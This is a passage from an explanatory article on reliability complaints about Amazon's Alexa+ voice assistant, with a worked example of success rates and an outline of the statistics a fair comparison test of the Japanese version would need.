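In Wroclawski's home, by contrast, the original Alexa had become buggy and unreliable over the years, and home control may be his favourite part of Alexa+. Some of the satisfied Reddit users in TechRadar's article also praise home control. One of them said Reddit has so many complaints because people with problems are more likely to post there than people without them.

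Both sides could be right about their own homes. As an invented example, suppose a family uses the exact phrase the original Alexa expects for 80% of its commands. The old assistant gets 99% of those right, but only 30% of the loosely worded rest. Its overall success rate is

0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.30 ≈ 0.85

or 85%. If Alexa+ gets 95% right however the family phrases them, it is clearly better overall. Yet the familiar commands now fail five times as often as before, 5% of the time instead of 1%. Someone who had learned the fixed phrases would notice mainly the new failures, and a five-year-old would notice mainly that Alexa finally understands him.

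Many Alexa users in Japan are probably closer to the first case. They have had up to nine years to learn the fixed phrases, and they used the original Alexa far more to control appliances than to ask questions.

#### Amazon's answer

In response to complaints about delay, Amazon says its newest Echo devices, which it optimized for Alexa+, should respond faster. Users commenting on Rotter's article confirmed this, though he noted that the new models cost much more. Tuohy also blamed underpowered hardware for part of her trouble, but Siegler doubted that hardware was the issue.

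Better hardware could plausibly help with speed and with detecting whether someone is talking to the device, but it is less likely to fix the other complaints. The large models run on Amazon's servers, so a new speaker would not stop Alexa+ from turning up the heating when somebody asks for a brighter lamp. Thalberg had bought a new device and was still unhappy, but he doesn't name it or say which of his devices were slow.

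Rausch responds to complaints in general by saying that Amazon can fix the faults it hears about, and that customers can report them by telling Alexa. He joked that he had never shipped a product that made reporting bugs so easy. This probably helps Amazon find faults, but customers still have to put up with them until Amazon fixes them.

#### What a proper test would need

The reviews show that Alexa+ has failed at simple commands in several countries, as recently as November 2026, including commands that the original Alexa could carry out. They don't show how often this happens. They also don't prove that the language model is the cause, because Amazon rebuilt much of the surrounding software at the same time. Wroclawski's curtain responded to simple commands once Alexa+ recognized it, so the fault may have been in the device list rather than in how the model interpreted his commands.

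Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the Japanese version of Alexa+ that counts errors or measures response times. Even the waiting times in the American reports are users' estimates.

A test of this kind wouldn't need special equipment. A tester could give both assistants the same Japanese commands, in the same room with the same lamp, and record the delay and whether the right thing happened. The test would need many commands, though. Suppose the original Alexa fails 1% of the time and Alexa+ 3%. Over a week of twenty requests a day, a family should expect one or two failures from the original and about four from Alexa+. In roughly one such comparison out of six, Alexa+ would by chance have no more failures than the original.

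A tester would need to give each assistant about 770 commands to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. A week at home is enough to expose a very bad assistant, as Thalberg's seems to have been, but it can't show whether Alexa+ is slightly less dependable than its predecessor. The Japanese commands should also include the fixed phrases people already use, looser versions of the same requests, and requests for delayed actions, such as turning off the air conditioner in an hour.
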